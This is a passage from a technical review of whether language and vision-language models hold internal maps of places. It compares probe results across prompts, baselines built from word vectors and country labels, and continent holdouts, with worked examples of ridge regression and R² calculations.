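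Putting the same ten random tokens before every place would help to distinguish these explanations, because the shift they cause would be constant and cancel out, as it does when the prompt is a question. If the probe's accuracy recovered, the original drop was mostly due to noise that differed from place to place. If it stayed low, the gibberish was probably interfering with the model's recognition of the names. Putting an ordinary but irrelevant sentence before each name would be a better test of everyday changes in wording than random tokens.

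The drop for names in capital letters is easier to explain, because "LYON" probably breaks into different tokens from "Lyon". Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that this interferes with the early step in which a model assembles the pieces of a name. Capitals therefore test the effect of spelling more than the effect of what the prompt asks. A model has to recognise a place before it can either locate it on an internal map or retrieve memorised coordinates, so the drop doesn't favour either explanation.

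Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares probes with a "floor", the R² that simple features of the input text can reach without a language model. For the world and US places, the spelling of the names alone gives half to two-thirds of the raw R². Putting a question in front of a name doesn't change its spelling, so some of the apparent robustness to rewording may come from information in the spelling.

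This also affects how we should judge the size of a drop. Garg proposes measuring a probe by the share of the available range it recovers,

$$U = \frac{R^2 - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

where the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. Take an invented case with a floor of 0.5 and a ceiling of 1. If a new prompt lowers R² from 0.9 to 0.8, the score has dropped by a ninth, but $U$ has dropped from 0.8 to 0.6, which is a quarter of what the model had contributed beyond spelling. By this measure, the damage from random tokens and capitals would look worse than it does in raw R².

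### A new probe for each prompt

The result also depends on whether Gurnee and Tegmark trained a new probe for each prompt or reused the bare-name probe. They don't say explicitly, but their description suggests they trained a new one each time, because they created a new activation dataset for every prompt and their method fits a ridge regression to an activation dataset.

If so, the experiment shows that location can still be decoded when the prompt changes, but not that the model encodes it in the same way. To test that, the researchers would have to train a probe on bare names and apply it, without retraining, to activations from the coordinate question.

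The difference is easy to see in the toy model with Oslo, Cairo and Lisbon, where the probe was

latitude = 43 − 4.5 × (number 1) + 8.5 × (number 2)

longitude = 11 + 20 × (number 1)

Suppose a coordinate question adds 1 to the first number for every place. The old probe then puts everything 20 degrees too far east and 4.5 degrees too far south. Its prediction for Rome moves from the Adriatic to the outskirts of Ankara, and R² for the longitudes of the three original cities falls from 1 to −0.5. A new probe would differ only in its constants and would score as well as before.

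If the question instead swaps the two numbers, the old probe puts Oslo in Iran and Cairo in the Atlantic off Ireland. A new probe would again do as well as the old one did on bare names, because training would swap its weights.

The same is true for real activations with thousands of numbers. Let $A$ be the matrix of bare-name activations, and suppose a question turns it into $A' = AR$, where $R$ is any rotation or reflection, so that $RR^T = I$. With the same $\lambda$, the predictions of a newly fitted ridge regression are

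$$A'(A'^TA' + \lambda I)^{-1}A'^TY = AR\,R^T(A^TA + \lambda I)^{-1}R\,R^TA^TY = A(A^TA + \lambda I)^{-1}A^TY$$

These are exactly the predictions of the original probe on the original activations. The rotation also cancels for held-out places, because their activations rotate in the same way. A prompt could therefore completely change the directions that encode location without changing the R² of a refitted probe.

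Such a large rotation seems unlikely, since the same layers process the name in both prompts. A constant shift or a change in only part of the signal is more plausible. Fitting a new probe for each prompt hides all of these changes, and would also hide a switch from one mechanism to another. For example, a model might have a rough regional signal when it reads a bare name and retrieve digits when the prompt asks for coordinates, and two separately fitted probes could still score about equally well.

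Gurnee and Tegmark already had the activations needed to test whether a probe transfers between prompts. They would only have had to apply the probe trained on bare names to the activations from the coordinate question. They did test probes on countries left out of training, but this changes the places and not the prompt. The individual neurons they found to track location could provide another test, because a neuron's weights are part of the model and don't change with the prompt. If the same neuron tracked latitude equally well in prompts with a question, random tokens or only the place name, this would be direct evidence of a stable direction.

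### Repeats on other models

Several people have repeated the bare-name part of the study. Garg retrained the New York probe on Llama-2-7B and got an R² of 0.218, against the published 0.219. Barenholtz reproduced the Llama-2 results for places around the world but explicitly left the findings about prompts out of the analysis. In the informal LessWrong post *there is a globe in your llm*, jacob_drori used the same world places on a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with no text before the names. The probes predicted positions on a globe as three coordinates, which avoids the jump in longitude at the 180th meridian.

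jacob_drori left out about 7,000 places because the model got their country wrong. This is 18% of the set, and it supports the concern that many of the names are unfamiliar to models. Removing them gives a cleaner picture of how a model represents places it knows. It also makes the scores hard to compare with those for Llama-2, since a model that knows the country has already done much of the work.

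There seems to be no published repeat of the full prompt experiment on a language model from 2025 or 2026. The closest is Decoupes and Guille's study of French municipalities, which found that questions usually helped compared with a bare name. Their results may differ because they read the last layer, while Gurnee and Tegmark's published scores come from 60% depth. Decoupes and Guille also trained on only 100 cities, compared with about 30,000 places in the world set. With so few examples, a probe benefits more from a prompt that makes the signal stronger or simpler, even if the same information is present without it. All their cities are in France, so knowing the country doesn't help, whereas it accounts for much of an R² of 0.9 on the world set. A question could therefore improve a model's representation of where in France a town is and barely change the world score.

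## Image-and-text models probed with five prompts

Prompts can have a much larger effect when a model sees a photograph of a place instead of its name. In *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026) trained probes on models that accept both images and text. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL family, the best R² on photographs of landmarks rose from about 0.75 without any text to 0.88 with a request for the coordinates.

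### How a photograph enters the model

These models have a vision encoder, a separate network that divides a picture into patches and turns them into vectors. Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, describe what happens next in LLaVA, an open model that Locatelli and colleagues also tested. A projection layer converts the encoder's output into vectors of the size that the language model expects, and the language model receives these image tokens followed by the text:

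$$\text{input} = [\,W g(X_v),\; H_t\,]$$

Here $X_v$ is the photograph, $g$ is the encoder, $W$ is the projection layer and $H_t$ holds the starting vectors of the text tokens.

The text comes after the image, so the causal mask stops it from affecting the image tokens. A probe that always read the last image token would give the same score for every prompt. Locatelli and colleagues instead used the last token of the whole input, which is an image token when there is no prompt and presumably the last token of the prompt when there is one. Adding a prompt therefore also changes which token the probe reads.

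The probe is a ridge regression that predicts latitude and longitude in degrees, as in the Llama-2 study. The landmark set has 5,000 photographs, each of a different landmark, so the probe never trains on a landmark it will be tested on. For ordinary photographs, Locatelli and colleagues sorted Flickr pictures by appearance into 40 groups, such as streets and food, and sampled 5,000 from each. These are some of the R² values without a prompt, taken at each model's best layer:

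| Photographs | CLIP-large | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Streets | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Signs | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Cliffs and mountains | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Food | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Objects | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

(The Gemma column is for the instruction-tuned version of Google's model.)

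CLIP was trained to match images to their captions and doesn't generate text. LLaVA uses a CLIP encoder and scores only slightly higher than CLIP-large, so much of its location signal is probably present before the language model processes the image. A model can evidently reach an R² of 0.7 without retrieving coordinates to write out.

Scoring well on landmarks seems to require either captions in training or a much larger network. Among models trained on the same collection of web images, a 300-million-parameter model that also learned from the captions scored 0.70 on landmarks. An image-only model of the same size scored 0.26, and an image-only model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.56.

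### What each prompt did

Locatelli and colleagues compared five prompt configurations on the landmark photographs:

| Configuration | Text added to the photograph | R² in the later layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | no significant gain |
| Random | 20 random tokens, drawn separately for each photograph | no significant gain |
| Photo location | "Where is this photo?" | higher |
| City and country | "What country and city was this picture taken in?", plus an instruction to give only the names | higher |
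| Coordinates | "Guess the latitude and longitude of this image", plus an instruction to give only the coordinate pair | higher, up to 0.88 for Qwen |

On average, scores were higher when the question asked more explicitly about location. Locatelli and colleagues plot the results for each layer but give few exact values in the text, so it is hard to tell how much the scores differ between, for example, the city question and the coordinate question.

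The models also differed in how the signal changed through the layers. Without a prompt, R² rose up to a point and then levelled off or fell. LLaVA lost some of the signal as the photograph passed into the language model, and Gemma lost so much in the later layers that R² sometimes went below zero. With the coordinate prompt, Gemma's R² fell less, LLaVA's started to rise through the language layers, and Qwen's rose sharply.

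For Gemma, the prompt seems mainly to preserve a signal that was already there a few layers earlier. Locatelli and colleagues suggest that without a prompt the model gives less priority to geography because it doesn't need it to generate text. Preservation can't explain the result for Qwen, because 0.88 is higher than its best score at any layer without a prompt. The share of variance left unexplained fell from 0.25 to 0.12, which reduces the typical error by a factor of

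$$\sqrt{0.12/0.25} \approx 0.69$$

or by about 30%.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the prompt gave Qwen more information about location. An activation in Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 3,584 numbers, and with five-fold cross-validation each probe trained on only about 4,000 photographs. With so few photographs, the score depends partly on how easy the information is to read, as it did with the French towns. The end of the prompt can also collect information from every image token, whereas the no-prompt probe uses only what has reached the last image token.

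### Why names and photographs might differ

In Llama-2, putting a coordinate question before a place name changed the probe's score very little. The most obvious difference between that experiment and this one is where the probe reads the model's activations, which was at the last token of the name for Llama-2 and is presumably at the end of the prompt here, just before the model writes its answer.

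The random tokens are a partial check on this, since they also move the readout past the photograph and gave no significant gain. This suggests moving the readout isn't enough and the text has to be about location. But the random tokens differed between photographs, which adds noise, as it may have done for Llama-2. The noise could be worse here because the readout was presumably taken at one of the random tokens. A fixed but irrelevant question, such as "What colours are in this picture?", would avoid this noise.

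An experiment closer to the Llama-2 one would put the question before the photograph and read the last image token under every prompt. If R² still rose, the choice of token could not explain the increase.

### Identifying the place first

With a photograph, the model also has to identify what it sees before it can retrieve facts about it, which Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) call a two-hop problem in *Too Late to Recall*. Given a picture of a basilica on a hill, for example, it must first work out which city is shown, whereas the name "Lyon" already identifies the city, apart from any ambiguity in the name.

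They asked image-and-text models factual questions about things in photographs, then asked the underlying language models the same questions with the thing named in text. They kept only cases in which the image-and-text model could identify the thing in the photograph. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 19% correctly from photographs, while its language model, a chat version of Llama-2-7B, answered 30% correctly from text. The figures were 28% and 30% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 40% in both cases for Gemma-3-12B.

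The difference seems to come from how early each model identifies the picture. Venhoff and colleagues trained probes to recognise which of 50 kinds of object a photograph showed. The probes did well at every layer of Qwen and Gemma, but in LLaVA they did badly until the middle-to-late layers. Those layers come after the early feed-forward blocks, which Geva and colleagues found add associations to a name when the input is text. Copying the output of those blocks from the language model into LLaVA models recovered 35% of the lost accuracy, compared with 16% when it was copied to random positions.

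Cohen and colleagues found similar timing in LLaVA-1.5-7B with a different method. They ran the model on two photographs, copied the image-token activations from one run into the other at a single layer, and asked the model to name the subject. When they copied at layers up to 14, the model named the subject of the photograph the activations came from. The answer switched to the other photograph's subject at about layer 20, and copying after layer 25 had no effect. The subject's identity therefore reaches the text tokens fairly late, which would explain why LLaVA's location score rises through its language layers when the input ends with a prompt that can receive this information.

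But Qwen gained the most from the coordinate prompt, even though information about the subject is available from its first layers. If slow identification were the whole explanation, LLaVA should have gained the most. Perhaps the prompt causes Qwen to identify the particular landmark, when it would otherwise encode only something like "Gothic cathedral". The object probes don't test this, because recognising a kind of object is much easier than recognising one cathedral among many.

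Newer models still struggle to identify what a picture shows. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026) tested four of them, including Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, on questions about people, places and things in pictures. Naming the subject in the question fixed 84.9% of the failures it examined. So a prompt that encourages the model to identify the subject can help much more when the model is given a photograph than when it is given a name.

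### Differences in training

Unlike the base Llama-2 models, LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL were trained further to answer questions about images, so they may be more likely to start computing an answer when they reach the end of a question. This could produce a gain even if photographs and names were equally easy to identify.

Decoupes and Guille found that questions produced gains in newer text-only models, which gives this some support. But their last-layer readings may depend as much on the layer as on the training, since Gemma's signal also fades in the later layers without a prompt.

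Running the text experiment on LLaVA's own language model would separate these explanations better than comparing model families. Researchers could give it a landmark's name and then a photograph of the same landmark, asking the same question after each and taking the readout at the end of the question. If the question improved the scores for both, the improvement would not be due to the photograph.

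### Working out a location or recalling coordinates

Locatelli and colleagues conclude that a prompt may help the model "retrieve and refine geospatial information from the image representations". This does not establish whether the model estimates a location from visual features or identifies a landmark and outputs its memorised coordinates.

Two prompts that don't ask for numbers, "Where is this photo?" and the question about the city and country, also raised R². This is evidence against coordinate recall as the only explanation. However, a model could instead recall the country's name, and the probe could convert it to coordinates.

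Street photographs are useful because most of them presumably don't show a famous landmark. LLaVA does better on streets (0.80) than on landmarks (0.75), so it can't depend mainly on memorised landmark coordinates. It could be using architecture, road markings or the language on shop signs. Qwen does better on landmarks. Its 3-billion-parameter version scores 0.74 on them and 0.59 on streets, which suggests that it relies more on recognising particular places. Qwen's landmark score also rose sharply with the coordinate prompt, and recall is a more plausible explanation for that gain than for LLaVA's.

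All of these street scores are for photographs without a prompt. Locatelli and colleagues also ran the coordinate prompt, but not the other three, on ordinary photographs. The only exact score they report for the coordinate prompt is the 0.88 on landmarks. A similar gain on streets would support the view that the prompt helps a model work out the location.

The models' ability to recall facts from photographs gives another rough test of whether the coordinate prompt works by triggering recall. If it does, Qwen and Gemma should benefit more than LLaVA, because they recall facts almost as well from photographs as from names. Qwen fits this prediction, but Gemma doesn't, since the prompt mostly slowed its decline. This is weak evidence against recall, because there are only three model families and they differ in many other ways.

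Locatelli and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorised captions. They removed every Flickr photograph whose caption contained coordinates (17 of 200,000) or a country name (17,634), and retrained the probes. No score fell by more than 0.025, and the score for streets went up. This is decent evidence that a few revealing captions weren't responsible for the results on ordinary photographs. We can conclude little from it about landmarks, because a model can learn the Eiffel Tower's coordinates from an encyclopedia article and connect them to any picture of the tower.

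In a further experiment, they tried to change where Qwen2.5-VL-3B placed a landmark. They took photographs of two famous sites and replaced some of the numbers in the first-layer activation for one with the matching numbers for the other, choosing those the location probe weighted most heavily. With half of the numbers replaced, the model said Egypt's Step Pyramid was in Rome. Across 208 pairs, replacing 60% of the numbers changed the stated location as intended in 78% of cases, compared with 41% when the numbers were picked at random.

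This suggests that the model uses some of the information the probe reads. But only 12% of the descriptions kept the original landmark's name, and just 11% changed the location while keeping the name, compared with 6% for random numbers. The swap usually disrupted the landmark's identity along with its location. That would make sense if Qwen derives the location from the landmark's identity, but replacing more than half of an activation is a crude intervention and could disrupt both for unrelated reasons.

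Errors for individual landmarks, with and without the coordinate prompt, would better distinguish recall from interpretation. If the prompt triggers recall, the error for the Eiffel Tower should shrink to a few kilometres while the error for an obscure chapel stays much the same. If the prompt helps the model interpret what it sees, the improvement should be spread more evenly. Locatelli and colleagues report errors by continent, apparently only for photographs without a prompt. In that condition, Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a median error of about 1,000 km on the landmark set, ranging from 800 km in Europe to 9,200 km in Oceania.

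## Llama-2 against word vectors and country labels

Putting a coordinate question before a place's name barely changed how well probes could read location from Llama-2's activations. The result would be the same if the activations held little more than each place's country, because the question doesn't change which country a place is in. Gurnee and Tegmark saw this problem and ran several checks. In 2026, Barenholtz used the same worldwide places to compare Llama-2 with simple country labels and with word vectors, which no prompt can affect.

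### How country labels turn into coordinates

Suppose a model's activations contain three on-off numbers, one each for Norway, Egypt and Portugal, and nothing else about location. A researcher trains a latitude probe on two towns from each country and tests it on a third:

| Country | Training towns | Prediction for any town there | New town | True latitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Oslo (60), Tromsø (70) | 65 | Bergen | 60 |
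| Egypt | Cairo (30), Aswan (24) | 27 | Luxor | 26 |
| Portugal | Porto (41), Faro (37) | 39 | Lisbon | 39 |

All Norwegian towns have the same activation, so the best the probe can do is predict their average. The squared errors for the three new towns add up to 26. The squared distances of their true latitudes from their own average add up to 589, so

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{26}{589} \approx 0.96$$

The probe correctly puts Bergen far north of Luxor even though the model has neither a map nor memorised coordinates, because the probe learned country positions from its own training data.

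Leaving both Egyptian towns out of training shows that the probe relied on country labels. The Egypt number is zero for every remaining training town, so ridge regression gives it a weight of zero, and the probe predicts the average of the other two countries for Luxor. The predicted latitude is 52° N. If the probe also predicts longitude, it gives about 3° E, which places Luxor in the North Sea off the Dutch coast.

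With a map-like activation, such as one where a number rose by 1 for every ten degrees north, the Norwegian and Portuguese towns would be enough to fix that number's weight at 10, and the probe would put Luxor at the right latitude. A group holdout checks for this by training a probe with every place in one country or region left out, then testing it on those places.

### Leaving out countries, states and kinds of place

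Gurnee and Tegmark held out one country, US state or New York borough at a time. They scored the probes by proximity error, the share of other predictions that land closer to the true location (0.5 for random predictions). The table gives averages over the groups, first when the training data included other places from the same group and then when it didn't.

| Model | World: included | World: held out | US: included | US: held out | New York: included | New York: held out |
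|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.071 | 0.170 | 0.144 | 0.192 | 0.331 | 0.473 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.068 | 0.156 | 0.144 | 0.189 | 0.319 | 0.470 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.071 | 0.164 | 0.121 | 0.188 | 0.262 | 0.433 |

Holding out a country more than doubled the error, but 0.164 is still far better than the 0.5 expected from random predictions. It is less clear whether it is far better than a probe given only country labels would score. That probe would predict the training average for every held-out place, as it did for Luxor. If the held-out country lay near that average, few other predictions would land closer to the true locations, and the proximity error would be low. The labels-only score could therefore be well under 0.5, but Gurnee and Tegmark don't report it.

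Gurnee and Tegmark's maps of the held-out countries are better evidence. They show each country's predicted position alongside its true position and the average of the training data. With country labels alone, every prediction would fall at that average. The predictions instead moved away from it in roughly the right direction, but ended up in the wrong place. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has a coordinate system of its own and that the probe memorises how to convert it into degrees.

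They also point out that a hierarchy of on-off features could do the same. Suppose the activations include a feature for "Arabic-speaking" as well as one for Egypt. The probe would learn from Sudan and Libya that Arabic-speaking places tend to be in the south, and it would shift its prediction for Egypt southwards even if the model had no map.

Country labels can't explain the probes' good scores on the US set, because every place in it is in the same country, but state labels could. Holding out a state raised the 70B model's proximity error from 0.121 to 0.188, a smaller increase than for countries, which suggests that the probe used more than state labels. In New York, the error for a held-out borough was close to random.

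A latitude probe could also be adding up one direction for cities and another for lakes. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark held out one kind of place at a time, except for kinds that made up most of a set, such as towns and other populated places in the world set. The 70B model's error rose from 0.113 to 0.147 for the world and from 0.173 to 0.203 for the US, so the probe mostly uses the same directions for different kinds of place. A probe that relied on country labels would also pass this test, since Milan and Lake Como share the label "Italy".

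Gurnee and Tegmark also reduced the probe's capacity to memorise by giving it only each activation's position along the few directions in which the activations vary most, known as principal components. This cut the number of weights by a factor of 100 to 1,000. As they added components back, Spearman correlation rose much faster than R². The probe needed few components to put places in roughly the right order, but many more to predict their coordinates accurately. They conclude that location is a large enough part of the activations to show up in the top dozen components.

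Regional vocabulary could also produce this pattern. If place names differ most by region, for example between South Asia, Latin America and Europe, a few components would be enough to put the places in a rough geographic order.

### Maps from newspapers and a novel

The idea that ordinary word use contains geography is older than large language models. *Language Encodes Geographical Information* (Louwerse and Zwaan, 2009) applied latent semantic analysis to samples of three to five million words each from the Wall Street Journal, the New York Times and the Los Angeles Times. This method records which paragraphs each word appears in and compresses that record into a vector of 300 numbers per word. Two cities get similar vectors if they appear in similar contexts, even when no paragraph mentions both.

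Louwerse and Zwaan computed the similarity of every pair among 50 large US cities and used multidimensional scaling, a standard method, to arrange the cities on a plane with similar ones close together. They used the cities' true coordinates only to score the result, and the correlations were 0.53 for the Wall Street Journal, 0.43 for the Los Angeles Times and 0.28 for the New York Times. The maps were poor, since these correlations explain only 28%, 18% and 8% of the variance, but they were better than chance. Counting how often the cities occurred together gave a similar finding.

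Maps of this kind have no fixed orientation. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) notes that the text gave no way to tell latitude from longitude, or a correct map from one with north and south swapped. A linear probe gets its orientation from the labelled training places, an advantage that Louwerse and Zwaan's method lacked.

*Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012) reports that *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth. The novel doesn't list latitudes and longitudes for its towns, so any layout recovered from the text must come from how it uses their names.

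Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, found only limited geographic information in the language models of the time. The largest models did best, and the paper suggests these models could have learned geography from indirect co-occurrence, where two names appear alongside the same words. Barenholtz notes that the models in that study predicted city coordinates no better than Word2Vec, a method that learns one fixed vector per word.

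Gurnee and Tegmark attributed the limited result to model size and criticised the earlier word-vector studies for covering only a few hundred well-known cities. But they didn't test word vectors on their much larger dataset.

### Word vectors on the Llama-2 places

Barenholtz ran that missing comparison, using the same training and test places and the same kind of probe. A static word vector is learned from the words that occur near a given word or entity, and it stays the same whatever the prompt. For a name such as "Canary Islands", Barenholtz averaged the vectors for "canary" and "islands". The vectors came from three published sets, including GloVe, which was trained on six billion words of Wikipedia and news text.

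For comparison, Barenholtz gave each name on its own to Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B and took the activation at its last token. The table shows results for the 6,690 test places that GloVe covers. The right-hand columns show how well each method orders places within a country, measured as the correlation between predicted and true values after subtracting the country's average from both.

| Input to the probe | R² latitude | R² longitude | Within-country latitude | Within-country longitude |
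|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Word2Vec | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Llama-2-7B before its first layer | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Average position of the true country | 0.96 | 0.97 | none | none |

So averaged word vectors can explain about half the variance. Llama-2's starting vector for the last token, before any attention, can explain about as much. That token is often only a fragment of the name, but a fragment like "grad" or "pur" is a clue to where a town is.

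Llama-2 is clearly better than this. One advantage it has is that it can work out which place a name refers to. Averaged vectors for "San" and "José" are no help in telling the city in California from the capital of Costa Rica. To see how much this matters, Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives every Wikipedia article its own vector. Training fits the vector to the words around links to the article and to the other articles it is linked with. The places with such a vector give these results:

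| Input to the probe | R² latitude | R² longitude | Median error (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 |
| Wikipedia2Vec words, averaged over the name | 0.61 | 0.66 | 2,879 |
| Wikipedia2Vec vector for the place | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 |

A fixed vector for the right place therefore matches Pythia's R² without any processing of the name. The comparison somewhat favours the vectors, because the researcher specifies which place is meant, whereas a language model has to infer it. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the dataset. Barenholtz presents the result as an existence proof that associations can support most of the probe's score once the place is known.

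However, Pythia's median error is half that of the entity vectors, even though their R² is almost the same. This can happen because squaring gives large errors more weight. If a method puts every place 10 degrees off, its average squared error is 100. If another puts 84% of places 3 degrees off and the rest 24 degrees off, its average squared error is also about 100, but its median error is 3 degrees. Pythia is probably more like the second method, with good estimates for names it recognises and terrible ones for the others, while the entity vectors give a rough position for nearly everything.

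Familiarity affects Llama-2 as well. Barenholtz trained the probe on places with and without an entity vector, but its R² was 0.89 and 0.90 for places with one and 0.70 and 0.71 for those without.

The error sizes also allow a check on the idea that Llama-2 has memorised only the first digit or so. As worked out earlier, an R² of about 0.9 could come from a model that retrieves the tens digit for nine places in ten. The errors for those places would then be spread evenly between 0 and 5 degrees, and the median over all places would be about

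$$5 \times \frac{0.5}{0.9} \approx 2.8 \text{ degrees}$$

In a run with random training and test splits, Barenholtz found median errors for Llama-2-7B of 3 degrees in latitude and 8 in longitude. Only the latitude error fits the digit account. Texts that print a latitude normally print the longitude beside it, so a model that had memorised one should have memorised the other. Perhaps a linear probe has more trouble with longitude, which can have three digits. But knowing only the country would also give larger errors in longitude, because the United States, Russia and several other large countries span many more degrees from east to west than north to south.

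### How much is left inside a country

Predicting coordinates from the true country alone gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than Llama-2 on both. This baseline is given the country and doesn't have to infer it from the place name, so it isn't a rival model. Its scores show that almost all the variance in the world set lies between countries, with 4% in latitude and 3% in longitude lying within them.

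Barenholtz also replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for all test places in the same country, which removes any information about where a place lies within its country. R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and to 0.94 for longitude. Some of the gain comes from using the true country labels, which moves places the probe had put in the wrong country back towards the right one. Still, it is hard to claim that an R² of 0.88 demonstrates a detailed map when predictions that ignore differences within countries score higher.

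Another of Barenholtz's tests suggests that the within-country correlations of 0.35 and 0.23 understate the geographic detail in Llama-2's activations. Barenholtz subtracted the part of each activation that the country predicts and trained a new probe on the rest, and the within-country correlations rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The ordinary probe minimises total error, which is nearly all between countries, so the fit favours getting the country right over the order of towns within it.

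The new probe's overall R² was only 0.01, but this doesn't rule out the map explanation. Without the country averages, only 4% of the variance in latitude remains, so even a perfect map would score about 0.04. A correlation of 0.55 accounts for 0.55², or 30%, of that 4%, which is 0.012.

So the activations contain information about position within countries, but word associations might supply it. To test this, Barenholtz removed whatever the remaining activations shared with GloVe. The correlations fell from 0.55 and 0.53 to 0.46 and 0.39, while removing random directions with the same variance left them at 0.54 and 0.52. GloVe therefore accounts for part of the ordering of towns, but most of it remains. The rest could come from a map, or from finer associations than GloVe captures, such as the one between Munich and Bavaria.

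Most of the country-level signal overlaps with word vectors. Subtracting everything in Llama-2's activations that static word vectors could linearly predict removed at most a third of the activations' variance, but cut R² from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. When the vectors were assigned to the wrong places, R² barely fell.

Barenholtz didn't analyse the US and New York sets. These are harder tests because country labels can't distinguish between places within them, and it would be useful to know how well static vectors and state labels do there. The comparison also includes no model larger than the smallest Llama-2. Barenholtz claims only that high probe scores on new places can't establish that language models have internal maps, not that the models lack them.

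### Leaving out whole continents

In the example with Egypt, a real map allowed the probe to place a country it had never seen. Barenholtz put this to a harder test by holding out one continent at a time. These are the median errors in degrees, with latitude before longitude:

| Held out | GloVe | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 24.7 / 32.9 | 19.5 / 16.9 |
| Americas | 19.1 / 141.9 | 26.6 / 152.5 |
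| Asia | 12.0 / 76.9 | 6.5 / 70.3 |
| Europe | 37.8 / 38.7 | 34.4 / 23.6 |
| Oceania | 61.2 / 168.2 | 54.4 / 147.8 |
| Random places instead | 12 / 34 | 3 / 8 |

A southward error of 34 degrees would move Paris to the latitude of Senegal, and an eastward error of 152 degrees would move New York to about the longitude of Delhi. Across all five continents, Llama-2's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. The Wikipedia entity vectors scored −0.03 and −0.68.

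A probe can easily get a negative R² in this test. The Americas make up 31% of the places, so leaving them out moves the average longitude of the remaining places away from them. A probe that always guesses this new average misses the Americas' average by 1/(1 − 0.31), or about 1.4, times the distance between the Americas' average and the overall average. With rough average longitudes of 85° W for the Americas, 20° E for Africa, 8° E for Europe, 95° E for Asia and 150° E for Oceania, guessing the average of the remaining places would give an R² of roughly −0.7 over all continents. Llama-2's −0.64 is therefore about what a probe would get with no useful information about the missing continent's longitude.

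By the same estimate, guessing the average would be off by about 144 degrees for the Americas, 152 for Oceania and 102 for Asia. The Llama-2 probe was about 30 degrees closer for Asia, no closer for Oceania and slightly further off for the Americas.

Gurnee and Tegmark found that held-out countries moved in the right direction. The most important difference from their test is probably that a held-out country still has its neighbours in the probe's training data. If Egypt is missing, the probe can learn from Libya, Sudan and Israel, whose names have similar associations and, if the model has a map, nearby positions on it. If all African places are missing, the probe has to extend what it learned elsewhere to a region with nothing similar nearby.

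The two papers also use different measures. Gurnee and Tegmark checked whether the predicted centre of a country lay in the right direction from the training average, and a prediction can pass that test while being thousands of kilometres off. Such errors lower R². Model size is a less likely explanation, because Barenholtz used the 7B model, whose proximity error for held-out countries (0.170) was nearly the same as the 70B model's (0.164).

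Together, the results count against the simplest kind of map, in which one direction represents north and another represents east everywhere on Earth. They are compatible with both regional associations and a nonlinear map.

### From distance in the world to distance between vectors

Karkada and colleagues explain how word statistics could produce a map of the curved kind if co-occurrence depends only on distance. For words $i$ and $j$, with separate frequencies $P_i$ and $P_j$ and a joint frequency $P_{ij}$, they measure how much more often the words occur together than chance would predict:

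$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that training a model like Word2Vec roughly amounts to finding a vector $w_i$ for each word so that $w_i \cdot w_j$ is close to $M_{ij}$.

A small example shows how this produces a map. Four towns lie evenly spaced around a lake. Suppose $M$ is 1 for a town with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring towns and 0 for towns on opposite shores. Going round the lake, these vectors reproduce all of those values:

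| Town | Vector |
|---|---|
| North | (0.71, 0.71, 0) |
| East | (0.71, 0, 0.71) |
| South | (0.71, −0.71, 0) |
| West | (0.71, 0, −0.71) |

North and East, for example, give 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5, and North and South give 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The leading 0.71 is the same for every town and carries no information. The remaining two numbers are a map of the lake, and nothing in the calculation used a coordinate. (Any rotation or reflection of the map would fit equally well, so the vectors alone can't show which town is in the north.)

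For more towns, the same argument gives waves. The components of the vectors are eigenvectors of $M$, patterns across the towns that stay the same, apart from their size, when multiplied by $M$. If $M_{ij}$ is some function $C$ of distance and the towns are evenly spaced round a ring, a wave $e^{ikx}$ is such a pattern:

$$\sum_j C(|x_j - x_i|)\, e^{ikx_j} = e^{ikx_i} \sum_a C(|a|)\, e^{ika}$$

Here $x_i$ is a town's position, $k$ sets how fast the wave varies, and $a$ runs over the distances from one town to the others. The sum on the right is the same for every town, so multiplying by $M$ only rescales the wave.

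That sum also determines how strongly the wave appears in the vectors. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, as $e^{-d/\sigma}$, then with many towns the wave's amplitude is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k^2}}$$

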